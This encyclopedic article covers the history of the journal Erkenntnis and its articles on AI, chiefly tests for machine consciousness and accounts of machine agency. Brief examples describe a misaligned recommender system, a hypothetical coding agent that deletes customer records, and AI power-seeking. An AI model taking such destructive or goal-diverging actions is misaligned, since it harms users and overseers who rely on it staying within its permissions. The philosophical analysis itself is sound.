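# Erkenntnis, the philosophy journal, and its articles on AI agency

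## The journal: history, scope and selection of articles

*Erkenntnis* is an academic journal of analytic philosophy, now published by Springer. Its title is German for "knowledge" or "insight". Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach founded it in 1930. It stopped during the Second World War, and Carl G. Hempel, Wolfgang Stegmüller and Wilhelm K. Essler revived it in 1975. The subtitle, *An International Journal of Scientific Philosophy*, refers less to a subject than to a way of doing philosophy, with precise concepts and explicit arguments and in contact with the sciences. In recent years the journal has also published articles on artificial intelligence (AI), including some on whether a machine could be conscious and whether an AI system can act at all.

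### From the *Annalen* to *Erkenntnis*

Carnap and Reichenbach's *Erkenntnis* grew out of an existing journal, the *Annalen der Philosophie und philosophischen Kritik*. The *Annalen* had begun as a journal for the "as if" philosophy of Hans Vaihinger, a follower of Kant who thought that many useful ideas are fictions. In the mid-1920s the publisher Raymund Schmidt set up an International Society for Empirical Philosophy to revive the journal. As Milkov points out in *Die Berliner Gruppe des Logischen Empirismus*, the society had no members outside its Berlin branch. Joseph Petzoldt, an admirer of the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, founded that branch in February 1927 and became a co-editor of the *Annalen*. When Petzoldt fell ill in the spring of 1929, Reichenbach joined the board with two friends, the logician Walter Dubislav and Alexander Herzberg. By the end of June Reichenbach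 was writing to Carnap that the three of them had "the real power". Control of the society included control of the journal, which appeared in 1930 as *Erkenntnis*, a name Reichenbach chose.

Hempel (1975), in *The old and the new 'Erkenntnis'*, names the two public associations that backed the journal as the Society for Empirical Philosophy in Berlin, whose leading figures were Reichenbach, Dubislav and Kurt Grelling, and the Ernst Mach Association in Vienna. The Berlin society was the public forum of a smaller discussion group that had grown out of Reichenbach's university seminars, and the Vienna association was the public forum of the Vienna Circle around Moritz Schlick. These groups formed the movement called logical empiricism, which held that knowledge of the world rests on experience and used logic to analyse the claims of science.

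Milkov (2013), in *The Berlin Group and the Vienna Circle*, argues that *Erkenntnis* was a Berlin enterprise which the Viennese joined by invitation, although histories of the movement usually put Vienna first. Much of the argument rests on Reichenbach's letters. In one from 1938, Reichenbach recalled inviting the Vienna group to help edit the journal, and Schlick refusing because their views differed. By then the Vienna Circle had become the more famous group, and Reichenbach had reason to emphasize Berlin's role. But some of the evidence does not depend on Reichenbach's word. Authors sent their manuscripts to Berlin, and the covers of the first four volumes have Reichenbach's name in larger type than Carnap's.

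In his introduction to the first issue, Reichenbach argued that philosophers should work close to the procedures and results of the particular sciences, because analyzing how research proceeds and what it assumes should yield insight into all kinds of human knowledge. The objectivity and progress of science also gave the editors hope that philosophy could become objective knowledge instead of remaining a collection of conflicting "systems". In the same issue, Carnap argued in an article on the old and the new logic that modern symbolic logic was important to philosophy.

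The first volume includes a discussion of probability from a 1929 conference in Prague. In it, Grelling took up the principle of induction, which allows scientists to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Grelling said that science could predict nothing without this principle. Yet experience does not establish it, and it is not an empty truth of logic either. Grelling acknowledged having no solution and was content to have stated the problem clearly.

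The two editors, Carnap and Reichenbach, disagreed about the task of philosophy, as did their groups in Vienna and Berlin. Members of the Vienna Circle wanted to eliminate metaphysics, and at the height of the doctrine they held that a scientific statement has meaning only if it can be reduced to statements about what is given in experience. Milkov reserves the name "logical positivism" for this position. The Berliners, in Reichenbach's words, "avoided all theoretical maxims like those set up by the Vienna school" and worked on particular problems in physics, biology, psychology and logic. Reichenbach thought that philosophers should examine the logic of scientific theories because scientists, busy finding facts and building theories, could not spare the concentration this takes. Carnap replied that investigating facts belongs to science, and that logical analysis is left with investigating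 forms of language.

In 1931 this quarrel nearly ended the journal. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, had written a notice for *Erkenntnis* about Reichenbach's programme for a "philosophy of nature". Neurath called the expression misleading because it suggested that there could be meaningful philosophical sentences alongside the scientific ones. Reichenbach demanded that Neurath withdraw the piece and threatened to dissolve the journal.

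This dispute bears on what a journal of scientific philosophy can print. One example is the question of whether a machine has experiences beyond everything it does and everything one could measure in it. On the strict Vienna criterion, that would probably not count as a question at all. Reichenbach's programme leaves more room for it, at least as an inquiry into what the concepts and evidence of the relevant sciences can support.

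### Exile, closure and revival

Hitler's rise to power in January 1933 broke up the journal's Berlin group first. Reichenbach left for Istanbul that summer. Dubislav took over the society but, according to a letter from the journal's publisher Felix Meiner, believed a connection with *Erkenntnis* would harm his career. Dubislav killed himself in 1937. Grelling, a former managing editor of the journal, ran a philosophy colloquium in a French internment camp until 1942, when he was deported to Auschwitz and murdered.

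Meiner's Leipzig firm published seven volumes, the last for 1937/38. Neurath then planned to continue the journal as *Unity of Science*, which revived the old argument. Reichenbach objected in a December 1937 letter to the American philosopher Charles Morris that the title went back to a Viennese idea, taken from Wittgenstein, "that there is no science of philosophy". His protest had little effect, and volume 8 (1939–40) appeared as *The Journal of Unified Science (Erkenntnis)*, with both Neurath and Morris among the associate editors. The journal then ceased publication because of the war.

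Of the three philosophers who revived the journal after a 35-year gap, Hempel was the one with direct ties to the first series. According to the University of Pittsburgh's biographical note, he attended meetings of the Vienna Circle in the winter of 1929–30, returned to Berlin, and took a doctorate there in 1934 for work on probability under Reichenbach. He left Germany the same year and in 1937 became Carnap's research assistant in Chicago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* entry describes him as perhaps the most astute critic of the Vienna Circle's movement and credits him with helping to refine it into logical empiricism.

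In the four pages that opened the new series, Hempel recalled the "exhilarating sense" of a common enterprise in which philosophical claims were "amenable to support or criticism by logically rigorous arguments". A philosopher can meet that standard without holding any particular view of metaphysics or meaning, which helps explain how the journal could outlive its founders' doctrines.

*Erkenntnis*, interrupted by the war, resumed in 1975 with volume 9, continuing its original numbering. Heidelberg University Library's record lists its publishers since then as Reidel of Dordrecht from 1975 to 1987, Kluwer from 1988 to 2004, and then Springer. The journal continued to accept articles in German until the mid-1990s and now appears in English.

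### Editors, refereeing and access

Leon Horsten, a professor at the University of Konstanz who works on metaphysics, epistemology and logic, became editor-in-chief with the first issue of volume 89, in 2024. He succeeded Hannes Leitgeb, who had held the post since 2011 and whom some reference works still list as editor. In *Editorial*, published in March 2024, Horsten (2024) described a team of six editors, each responsible for roughly one area of analytic philosophy. Xinhe Wu had taken over metaphysics from Sven Rosenkranz. After Peter Brössel stepped down as review editor, Horsten ended book reviews, arguing that other journals now did them better or published more of them.

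On its aims-and-scope page, *Erkenntnis* promises authors substantial referee reports and a first decision in about three months, and gives its acceptance rate as "slightly below 10%". The page is undated, but at least some of it predates Horsten's editorship, since it still offers readers timely book reviews. The acceptance figure is probably still about right, because Horsten wrote that the rate had stayed relatively steady while submissions rose very steeply from 2011 on.

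As submissions grew and the acceptance rate held steady, *Erkenntnis* accepted more articles. For some years it accepted more than it could print, and authors waited a long time to see their work in an issue. Clearing that backlog raised the number of articles published per year, especially after 2019, and Horsten expected output to stay far above its level of a decade earlier. An increase in articles on a given subject, including AI, may therefore partly reflect the journal's overall growth.

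Referees judge whether an argument is new, careful and worth publishing, so acceptance does not mean that its conclusion is correct. One of the journal's declared objectives is to be a platform for the discussion of controversial issues, and two articles that contradict each other can both merit publication.

Refereeing is under strain across philosophy. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles, that referees have submitted AI-written reports, and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Weinberg is describing philosophy journals in general, but a surge of passable manuscripts would also add to the work of the limited supply of referees available to *Erkenntnis*, which already rejects nine papers in ten.

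The Max Planck Society's digital library (MPDL) classes *Erkenntnis* as a hybrid open access journal. In a hybrid journal, some articles are free to read, usually because the author or the author's institution has paid a fee, and the rest require a subscription. The open articles carry a CC BY licence, which lets others copy and adapt them as long as they credit the author.

### Where an article on AI fits

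The journal's aims and scope do not list artificial intelligence as a separate field. The listed fields include epistemology and the philosophy of science, mathematics, logic, language and mind. They also include metaphysics, philosophical psychology, neurophilosophy and practical philosophy, which covers ethics, the philosophy of action and the philosophy of law. The editors welcome other topics too. An author writing about AI therefore has to place the paper in one of the older fields, and can usually choose from several.

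The philosophy of mind covers articles on whether a machine could have experiences. Articles on whether an AI system acts, rather than merely producing outputs, belong to the philosophy of action. Ethics covers what people owe to such systems and what they may build or use, while the philosophy of science is relevant to any argument about tests and evidence. An article can easily fall under two of these fields. For example, an article on whether a test for machine consciousness works concerns both the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science.

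Horsten gives a broad account of "scientific philosophy", writing that the journal promotes scientific methods in every area of philosophy "in the spirit of logical empiricism", without being tied to that movement's "sometimes extravagant theoretical claims". The methods include logic, probability theory and statistics, the experimental methods of the natural and social sciences, and methods from computer science. This definition excludes few subjects, so the journal has to select articles by how their authors argue.

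The questions that philosophers of AI now ask fit easily into these fields. In *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), where Leitgeb works, lists questions such as whether autonomous AI must have consciousness, whether an intelligent agent must also be a moral agent, and whether machine learning solves the problem of induction. Grelling would have recognised the last of these. The list describes a research programme in Munich and is not a guide to what the editors of *Erkenntnis* accept.

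A general philosophy journal has not been the obvious place to publish work on AI agency. In *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, Weinberg (2026) quotes Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the philosophy of AI has often sat on the margins of the discipline, "aside from some work in logic and philosophy of mind". *Erkenntnis* has long been strong in both of those fields. Even so, the literature is scattered, and philosophers who write on AI for *Erkenntnis* also publish elsewhere. The reliable way to identify an *Erkenntnis* article is by its digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers give each article, which for this journal begins 10.1007/s10670.

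Three terms recur in the articles on AI, and each has a fairly settled core meaning.

*Agency* is the capacity to act. Philosophers usually explain it in terms of having goals, pursuing them with some independence, and acting for reasons. A commuter exercises agency by walking to the bus stop after hearing that the train is cancelled, but not when the crowd on the platform shoves them sideways.

*Misalignment* is the condition of an AI system that pursues goals other than those its designers or users want it to pursue. For example, people might open a video app to watch one good film before bed, but its recommendation system maximizes viewing time and keeps them up until two. The system is misaligned with its users, though it may be working properly. This definition depends on the previous one because it assumes that a system can pursue goals, and a philosopher who doubts that software has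 goals will ask what "misalignment" describes.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Someone who stubs a toe pulls the foot back and feels pain, and the pain is the phenomenal part. A mechanical leg with a pressure sensor could pull back just as fast, presumably without feeling anything, so we can't tell from the movement alone whether a system feels anything.

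## How to test whether a machine is conscious

For almost any behaviour that people take as a sign of experience, an engineer can build a device that, like the mechanical leg, produces the behaviour and does little else. Leonard Dung's *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness* (2023) starts from this difficulty, which philosophers call the gaming problem. One of its examples is trace conditioning, in which an animal or person learns to connect two stimuli separated by a gap, such as a tone and, a second later, a puff of air to the eye. Humans seem to need awareness for at least some forms of this learning, so researchers have proposed it as a sign of consciousness in animals. But a program of a dozen lines can do the same with a brief memory and a few if-then rules, and hardly anyone would think that it feels anything.

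Inspecting a machine's internal structure would make cheating harder, but theories of consciousness disagree about which structures matter. Dung wants a test that supporters of rival theories can all accept, so he tests behaviour and restricts which machines may take the test. He looks only for positive tests, in which a pass should count as evidence of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A failure may mean very little, since a conscious machine might have no senses to test or a mind unlike a human one.

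### Why a beatable test can still be a good test

Dung first argues for a "naturalness constraint", under which passing a test of consciousness gives good grounds for believing a machine conscious only if the machine is not an "ad hoc AI" with respect to that test. An ad hoc AI is a system that was built to pass a particular test but is clearly not conscious. Dung thinks such systems don't discredit the test. Opticians likewise keep using eye charts even though a patient could memorise one and recite the bottom line without seeing it, and they try to make sure that patients haven't studied the chart.

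The argument for it comes from the philosophy of science. A hypothesis is ad hoc if it was devised only to fit known evidence and has no other support. Most philosophers of science think that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was adjusted to fit it. Dung argues that machines are a similar case. If engineers built a robot to pass a test, their aim explains why it passes. A pass is surprising when the test played no part in the design, and consciousness then becomes a more serious possible explanation.

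A pass is evidence of consciousness to the extent that conscious machines are more likely to pass than non-conscious ones. Machines built to pass the test will pass whether or not they are conscious, so their results are not evidence either way. If someone gives a natural machine a 1% chance of being conscious, and thinks it is twenty times more likely to pass if it is conscious than if it isn't, a pass should raise their estimate to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute over Dung's article is about how large the factor of twenty should really be and whether anyone can estimate it.

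### Telling ad hoc machines from natural ones

The second claim is that people can recognise ad hoc AI in practice. Dung gives no exact definition of it and doubts that one is available, but he points out that scientists often agree that a particular hypothesis is ad hoc without having an exact definition of that either. For Dung, a machine is suspect if its training rewarded the very answers that the test looks for, or if nobody would have considered it a candidate for consciousness apart from its score. It is less suspect if the ability surprised its designers, if they finished it before the test existed, or if its design follows a theory of how consciousness works instead of aiming at a particular behaviour. Some cases are borderline, and Dung gives a pass more weight the more natural, or less ad hoc, the machine is.

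Dung holds that two machines with the same structure and functions are equally natural with respect to a test, whatever their makers intended. This is in tension with the original argument, which used the makers' aim to explain why a machine passed. If one team designs a circuit to pass the test and another arrives at an identical circuit by accident, then on Dung's view both machines are ad hoc or neither is, even though only the first team's success is unsurprising. I think most readers would agree that the solution is to treat a machine's history as evidence of its structure.

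 A machine built for a test usually contains a narrow shortcut, and the shortcut spoils the evidence however it got there.

### The evidence from animals

If ad hoc machines do not count, Dung's third claim, that the best tests of animal consciousness are also good positive tests for machines, follows fairly directly. He takes his main test from Jonathan Birch's *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022). Birch's "theory-light" strategy assumes only that consciously perceiving a stimulus helps with a cluster of abilities relating to that stimulus. Besides trace conditioning, the candidate abilities are rapid reversal learning, in which the subject adjusts quickly when a learned rule flips, and cross-modal learning, which connects stimuli from different senses.

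None of these abilities is strong evidence alone. *Fishnition*, an article on fish cognition, mentions reports of trace conditioning in patients in a vegetative state and in subjects who did not consciously perceive the stimuli. The evidence from bees is also incomplete. In one experiment, bees learned to expect sugar about five seconds after an odour, but Birch notes that nothing showed they had learned the length of the interval. People do learn it when they time a blink to the puff of air.

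The theory-light strategy can tolerate some of this, because it requires only that consciousness makes an ability faster or more reliable. It tests whether the abilities appear and disappear together. Experimenters do this with masking, in which they show a picture very briefly and follow it at once with another. People then report not seeing the first picture, though it can still affect what they do. If an animal is conscious, masking should weaken or remove much of the cluster and leave other abilities unchanged. Dung proposes the same procedure for any machine with something like vision, once testers have worked out which durations and delays matter for that machine.

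His other test is a double dissociation task, in which conscious and unconscious processing push behaviour in opposite directions. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes one. In it, 36 people guessed which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. Before each guess a star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was clearly visible, people soon learned to pick the opposite chest. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before a mask appeared, they reported not seeing it and did worse than chance, so the unseen star must have drawn them to the wrong chest. Rhesus monkeys also learned from the visible cues, but with the brief ones they were right only 43.5% of the time and showed no learning over hundreds of trials.

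A longer cue is also a stronger signal, which might explain the difference without consciousness. Dung says the experimenters could rule this out for humans. When they told people about the brief cues, performance improved although the cues had not changed, and people reported noticing more of them. Monkeys can't be told about the cues, so Dung adopts a suggestion by Birch and Andrew Crump to find the duration at which behaviour flips, then see whether other abilities linked to consciousness appear at the same duration.

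The psychologist Robert Hampton doubts that the monkey experiment is a double dissociation. In *Animal consciousness*, he objects that a double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes, whereas the team varied only the cue's duration and used a single task. A stricter design can establish more. According to *Measuring unconscious cognition*, if two measures of visual information move in opposite directions, a single source of information cannot be driving both in a consistent direction. A change of direction in just one measure doesn't rule out a single source. The experiment still suggests a reflex towards the flash and a learned response that can override it, but showing that the learned response is conscious takes a further argument.

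### Two robots

An engineer who had read the monkey study could program a robot to pass both of Dung's tests. A timer would turn the robot's camera towards a star that appears for less than 50 milliseconds and away from one that stays longer. Another routine would shut down three small learning programs whenever a second image follows the first too quickly. Without the timer and the shutdown routine, nothing about the robot would make anyone wonder whether it has experiences. It is therefore an ad hoc AI, and passing the tests is no evidence that it is conscious.

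The designers of a hypothetical warehouse robot wanted it to combine sight, touch and sound when handling unfamiliar parcels, and had never heard of masking. Researchers later find that flashes shorter than 60 milliseconds draw its camera towards them, while it learns to treat longer flashes as a cue to look in the opposite direction. At the same threshold, the robot also becomes able to connect a flash with a delayed event, reverse a learned rule and link a flash with a sound. Masking removes all these abilities but leaves its emergency braking intact. By Dung's standard, there would be good reason to believe this robot is conscious.

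A sceptic could say that an image might have to last 60 milliseconds to enter the robot's short-term memory, and that all these abilities use that memory. They would then appear and disappear together whether or not the robot felt anything. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, similarly suggests that a noticeable cue could enter the monkeys' working memory and override a reflex without the monkeys being aware of the cue. Dung says there is no reason for such different tasks to need the same signal strength unless consciousness is involved, but a shared memory would be another reason, which is a serious problem for the argument.

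Dung concedes that a machine could pass the test while lacking some mechanism that consciousness requires. He replies that the same doubt applies to animals, and that no test offers proof. Someone who accepts global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when many processes in the brain can use it, can go further and say that entering a suitable shared memory is the same as becoming conscious. But that answer gives up the neutrality between theories that made the test attractive.

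### Does a language model count as ad hoc?

Large language models (LLMs) learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about pain, love, dreams and the mind. Whether this makes them ad hoc depends on the test. If the test is a conversation about inner experience, they fairly clearly are. Dung says that an AI trained on how humans answer questions about consciousness would be ad hoc for a test made up of such questions. It does not matter that its developers were trying to build a useful assistant.

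McClelland (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*. A human's report of experience is evidence of experience, but a completely different process produces a language model's words, and people who understand that process have reason not to trust the model's report. By the same reasoning, a model's denial that it has feelings is not much evidence if a developer trained it to say so.

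A model that processes video might, however, be natural with respect to the masking test, because training on novels doesn't obviously prepare a system to lose several abilities at once when one image closely follows another. Contamination is still a risk, since the model may have been trained on the masking literature, including Dung's article, which is free online. If asked in words how it would respond to a brief star, it could repeat the answer that humans gave. Testers would have to use actual images and unfamiliar tasks, and measure what the model does with them.

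An opponent could say that this is too generous, since training a model to imitate people in general also trains it to imitate their quirks. Dung accepts that a system prepared for many tests at once can still be ad hoc. His best reply is probably that this is a matter of degree, and that a pass counts for more the further the tested effect is from anything that training rewarded. Outsiders may be unable to judge that distance for models whose training data are secret.

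### Do human indicators carry over to machines?

A test that measures consciousness in humans may not measure it in anything else. In *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, Browning and Veit (2020) distinguish unconscious processing, which occurs in a being that is otherwise conscious, from nonconscious processing, which occurs in a being with no consciousness at all. Masking experiments compare conscious with unconscious processing in people, so they show what a human brain cannot do unconsciously. A machine with no experience might still do the same thing by other means.

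Browning and Veit draw a comparison with life. A biologist who studied only living and dead organisms might conclude that decomposition is a mark of not being alive. Rocks do not decompose, so they would count as living by this standard. Browning and Veit add that agreement among several indicators does not help much if they all rest on the same assumption. This applies to Dung's proposal, because masking and double dissociation both start from the contrast between conscious and unconscious perception in humans.

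Even an indicator that works in humans might not work in other beings. Browning and Veit call this the extrapolation problem. Animals share ancestry with humans and have similar nervous systems, so the same behaviour plausibly has the same kind of cause, but neither is true of machines. McClelland concludes that the evidence hits an "epistemic wall" at the boundary between organisms and AI. Nobody can explain why any physical process comes with experience, so even if an AI showed every known marker, it would be unclear whether it was conscious or mirrored conscious processing without feeling anything. He thinks the proper response is to take no view on whether such an AI is conscious.

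Dung answers that if a machine not designed to match humans shared a whole pattern of their strengths and failures, including their response to masking, consciousness would be the best explanation. Otherwise the match would be a strange coincidence. He thinks attributing consciousness to the machine would be no less justified than attributing it to bees or octopuses, whose nervous systems are too unlike the human one to support the attribution. That comparison is too favourable to machines because, as Browning and Veit point out, even distantly related animals share some evolutionary history with humans and may have deep similarities to them in their cells and development.

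McClelland's wall between organisms and machines also has a weakness. He extends the evidence from humans to chimpanzees and, more cautiously, to other organisms. Without a theory of why experience occurs, it is hard to say why the inference should weaken gradually across the animal kingdom but fail completely for silicon. McClelland cites the neuroscientist Megan Peters, who holds that the less a being resembles humans, the lower the starting probability that it is conscious. On that view, a natural pass would still be evidence of consciousness, but the final probability might remain rather low. Dung's conclusion that people should treat such a machine as conscious would then depend partly on how much risk of mistreating it they are willing to accept.

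In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik propose a more gradual way to validate the tests. Researchers would begin with cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as responsive adults, and see which tests give matching results. They would then move to patients with brain injuries and to animals, adjusting their confidence in each test at each stage. Machines would come late in the sequence. Researchers would still need to justify each step to a less familiar population, but they would know which tests had already failed before trying any on a robot.

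### Schneider's tests

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests for AI. In the AI Consciousness Test, developed with Edwin Turner, testers keep an intelligent system away from the internet and from information about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as surviving the deletion of its program. If it grasps them readily, the best explanation is supposed to be that it has had experiences itself. In the Chip Test, surgeons replace a person's brain with silicon chips, one small part at a time, while the person checks by introspection whether any experience is missing.

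In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue that both of Schneider's tests have an "audience problem". People want such tests because they worry that a machine could seem conscious without having the right internal structure. But the isolated AI might have a structure that produces its answers by mechanically associating deletion with death and death with sadness, so anyone who had this worry before the test should still have it afterwards. In the chip test, a good replacement chip would send the rest of the brain the same signals as the original tissue, so the person would report feeling thirsty as usual, whether or not the feeling was still there.

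Dung sees Schneider's ban on information about consciousness as partly an instance of his own constraint. The ban has to be stricter than the constraint because a clever system might work out suitable answers from general knowledge, but the system must still know enough to understand the questions. Dung's tests do not require this balance. They still face the audience problem, since masking data will not persuade someone who doubts that silicon can support experience. But Dung claims only that his tests give fallible grounds for attributing consciousness, and he thinks a version of Schneider's conversational test could be useful for machines that have no senses.

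### Tests of current models

Some recent work goes back to asking the machines whether they are conscious. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a study that asked several open-weight models, which anyone can download, many questions about sentience. The models did not report being sentient. The researchers then applied "truth-classifiers", which use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it is being truthful, and found no evidence that the models were being untruthful. This is better than taking the answers at face value, but an answer the classifiers rate as truthful can still be wrong if the model has merely learned that language models are not sentient.

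Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness, because current models are good at so many tasks. *Assessing Consciousness-Related Behaviors in Large Language Models Using the Maze Test* (2025) describes a test of whether models can navigate a maze while keeping track of space and perspective. Success would show a useful skill, but it is less directly linked to experience than the results of the masking experiments, where human subjects can say what they saw. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that, for a strict behaviourist, current language models may already partly pass a Turing test for consciousness. It adds that relying on such a result is a problem because there is no confirmed conscious AI against which to calibrate the test.

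Researchers have responded by asking for more kinds of test. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) reports a proposal for a "toolkit" that does not assume any one theory of consciousness is correct. Others doubt that better tools will settle the matter soon. Schwitzgebel, in his book draft *AI and Consciousness* (2026), argues that experts do not know whether near-term AI will be conscious and that society will not find out. Birch, whose animal test Dung borrows, warns in *AI Consciousness* that users will mistake mimicry for a humanlike mind. He also warns that AI might develop an alien form of consciousness that current theory is too immature to confirm or rule out.

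*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) gives the most direct warning to anyone who wants to use Dung's method. It examines the effects of applying a human test to a language model. The test concerns access to information, not felt experience, and looks for two distinct states in a set of responses. The researchers ran the test's statistical models on simulated data in which the underlying change was gradual. At the setting where thresholds varied most, the unchanged test detected two states in 651 of 1,000 runs. A tester looking for a sharp threshold between conscious and unconscious processing in a machine could therefore find one in a system that changes only gradually.

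## Machine agency, misalignment and social AI

A machine could pursue goals without feeling anything, so a test of consciousness cannot settle whether it is an agent. Philosophers who write for *Erkenntnis* have often published their work on machine agency in other journals. PAIR, a centre for philosophy and AI research at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, lists the publications of three of these philosophers, Leonard Dung, Björn Lundgren and Ian Robertson. Many of their papers concern AI, but only two of those appeared in *Erkenntnis*. These are Dung's article on tests of consciousness and Lundgren's *How Social Should AI Be?* (2025), on whether machines should take over jobs that consist largely of dealing with people. Dung published his account of machine agency in *The Philosophical Quarterly* and his main argument about misalignment in *Synthese*.

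### Five dimensions of agency

A program could be an "agent" in the engineering or legal sense without having the goals, independence and reasons that philosophers usually look for. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that the phrase "intelligent agent" was on the cover of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 1995. Engineers have since used the word for all sorts of programs. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf.

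Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) asks which AI systems are agents, and argues for describing each system by a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and how far it can affect the world directly, make long-term plans and act for reasons. A chess program may plan further ahead than a robot vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner can act directly on its surroundings, so neither has to be more of an agent overall.

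A present-day coding agent is a language model connected to tools for searching a company's files, changing them and running programs. For example, a programmer tells one that an online shop is charging sales tax twice, and goes to lunch. The agent finds two functions that both add the tax, deletes one, runs the shop's tests and finds that refunds no longer work. It restores the function, changes the code that calls it, tests again and writes a short report.

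The agent does best on goal-directedness. When the failed test ruled out one approach, it found another way to get the same result. In his work on misalignment, Dung says that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is typically true when the system aims for the same state in many situations and despite disturbances. By that standard, the agent clearly had the goal of fixing the tax error.

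Autonomy is harder to score. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply Dung's account to language models and rate their autonomy as low because they need external prompts. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes current agents as self-directed because they start their own planning and criticise and revise their own work. Both descriptions fit the coding agent, which was given its task but chose every step. The need for a prompt also seems a rather shallow limit, and who or what sets the agent's goals probably matters more. If a timer started the agent each night with a standing instruction to look for errors, nobody would need to prompt it, but it would hardly be much more of an agent.

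Millière and Buckner also give language models a low score for effects on the world, because the models lack direct physical interaction with it, and compare them to passive tools. That comparison fits a chatbot, whose words have no effect until somebody acts on them, but the coding agent's commands run without anyone in between. If it deletes the shop's customer records, its lack of a body makes little difference to the loss.

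An agent of this kind plans competently but narrowly. It can work for hours, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models learn to look ahead when planning moves in text-based games. But once the agent has fixed the tax error, it usually has no further goal, whereas the programmer may also be hoping for a promotion in the spring.

### Acting for reasons

The last dimension is the most disputed. If the programmer asks the agent why it restored the function, it will answer that refunds depended on the function. If a human colleague gave that answer, it would normally count as acting for a reason. *Interrogating artificial agency* sets out one objection, that a system cannot have reasons without some understanding and that artificial systems have none. On this view, if agency requires reasons, artificial systems are not agents.

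One reply is that some actions are too primitive to need reasons or a mind. That may be enough to defend the idea that a machine can act, but such actions would not count toward Dung's fifth dimension. *Interrogating artificial agency* also considers the view that machine agency is parasitic on human agency, and replies that a parasitic agent can still act.

*Should Care Robots Answer?* takes a middle position. It compares a human carer with a robot called NAO and accepts that the robot's behaviour does not reflect a judgement about reasons. But the robot has programmed and learned structures that guide its choice between alternatives, and people can use these to explain what it did, so the article treats them as functional equivalents of reasons. On this view, the coding agent could score fairly well, but only if it repaired the function because refunds depended on it. A plausible explanation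 given afterwards would not be enough. Testers could check by removing the dependence and seeing whether the agent still restored the function.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people often attribute beliefs and desires because of a stable pattern of behaviour, without referring to any particular mental episode. Someone who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming believes that eating meat is wrong, even while asleep. A language model could have beliefs in this sense if its behaviour were stable enough, though a model that changes its view whenever a user pushes back would be a poor candidate.

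Patrick Butlin separates agency from desire. He wrote *Sharing Our Concepts With Machines* for *Erkenntnis* in 2021, but his later article on language agents appeared in *Inquiry*. As Millière and Buckner explain his view, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their usefulness in reaching a goal several steps away. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Many agents built on language models arguably meet the standard for agency, but most do not meet the one for desire because designers specify their goals.

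In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (*Philosophia*, 2024), Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that machines could be blameworthy, using an approach that draws on desire and "quality of will". If a machine can be blamed only when its conduct shows what it wants or cares about, Butlin's second standard is a serious obstacle to blaming machines. The coding agent that wiped the customer records would be an agent, but the blame would belong to the people who gave it permission to delete them.

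Butlin answers Dung's starting question more clearly than Dung does. Dung's profiles set no obvious point at which a system becomes an agent, and without weights for the five dimensions, they often can't be used to rank two systems. Dung could fairly say that a profile is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. He tentatively suggests that his account may help explain whether agency contributes to moral status and when AI systems might seek power. Someone worried about power-seeking would look first at planning and direct effects on the world, and might not care whether the system acts for reasons in any deep sense. But a court deciding whether a machine acted would still need a threshold.

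### Does a capable machine know how?

Robertson's *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How* (2024), an *Erkenntnis* article, is about a theory in J. Adam Carter's book *Autonomous Knowledge*, not autonomous machines, though it can look relevant to this debate. As an anti-intellectualist, Carter denies that knowing how to do something is just a matter of knowing facts. His version of the view is unusual because it still requires a person exercising know-how to have a particular kind of cognitive grasp of the mechanism by which they perform the action.

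The difficulty concerns agents with simpler minds, such as a squirrel that has learned to open a bird feeder. The squirrel seems to know how to open it, but probably has little grasp of how it does so. Carter recognises that his theory may imply that such agents lack know-how, and he draws on work by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard to avoid this. Robertson argues that this attempt fails. His conclusion does not refute the theory, since Carter might find a better defence or accept that the squirrel has an ability but not know-how.

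A defender of Carter could also make the required grasp less demanding, so that the squirrel perhaps needs only some sense of which movements open the lid. But a robot arm with an internal model of its own joints might have that too, so the robot could meet the same standard. Some anti-intellectualists would welcome this result. Others would have to find a difference between the squirrel and the robot that doesn't rely on the more demanding kind of grasp.

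Robertson's objection to Carter is somewhat weaker when the example is a machine. The objection works because most people are confident that simple agents know how to do things, so a theory that implies otherwise looks wrong. Few people are as confident about a robot arm. If Carter's theory implies that the arm merely works well, many readers will think that is correct.

### Misalignment

No *Erkenntnis* article on misalignment has been found. PAIR's list includes several papers on the subject, all in other journals, but it covers only one centre, so *Erkenntnis* may have published work on misalignment by other authors. Dung's 2023 *Synthese* article is still relevant because it shows that an AI system needs little agency for misalignment to be a concern.

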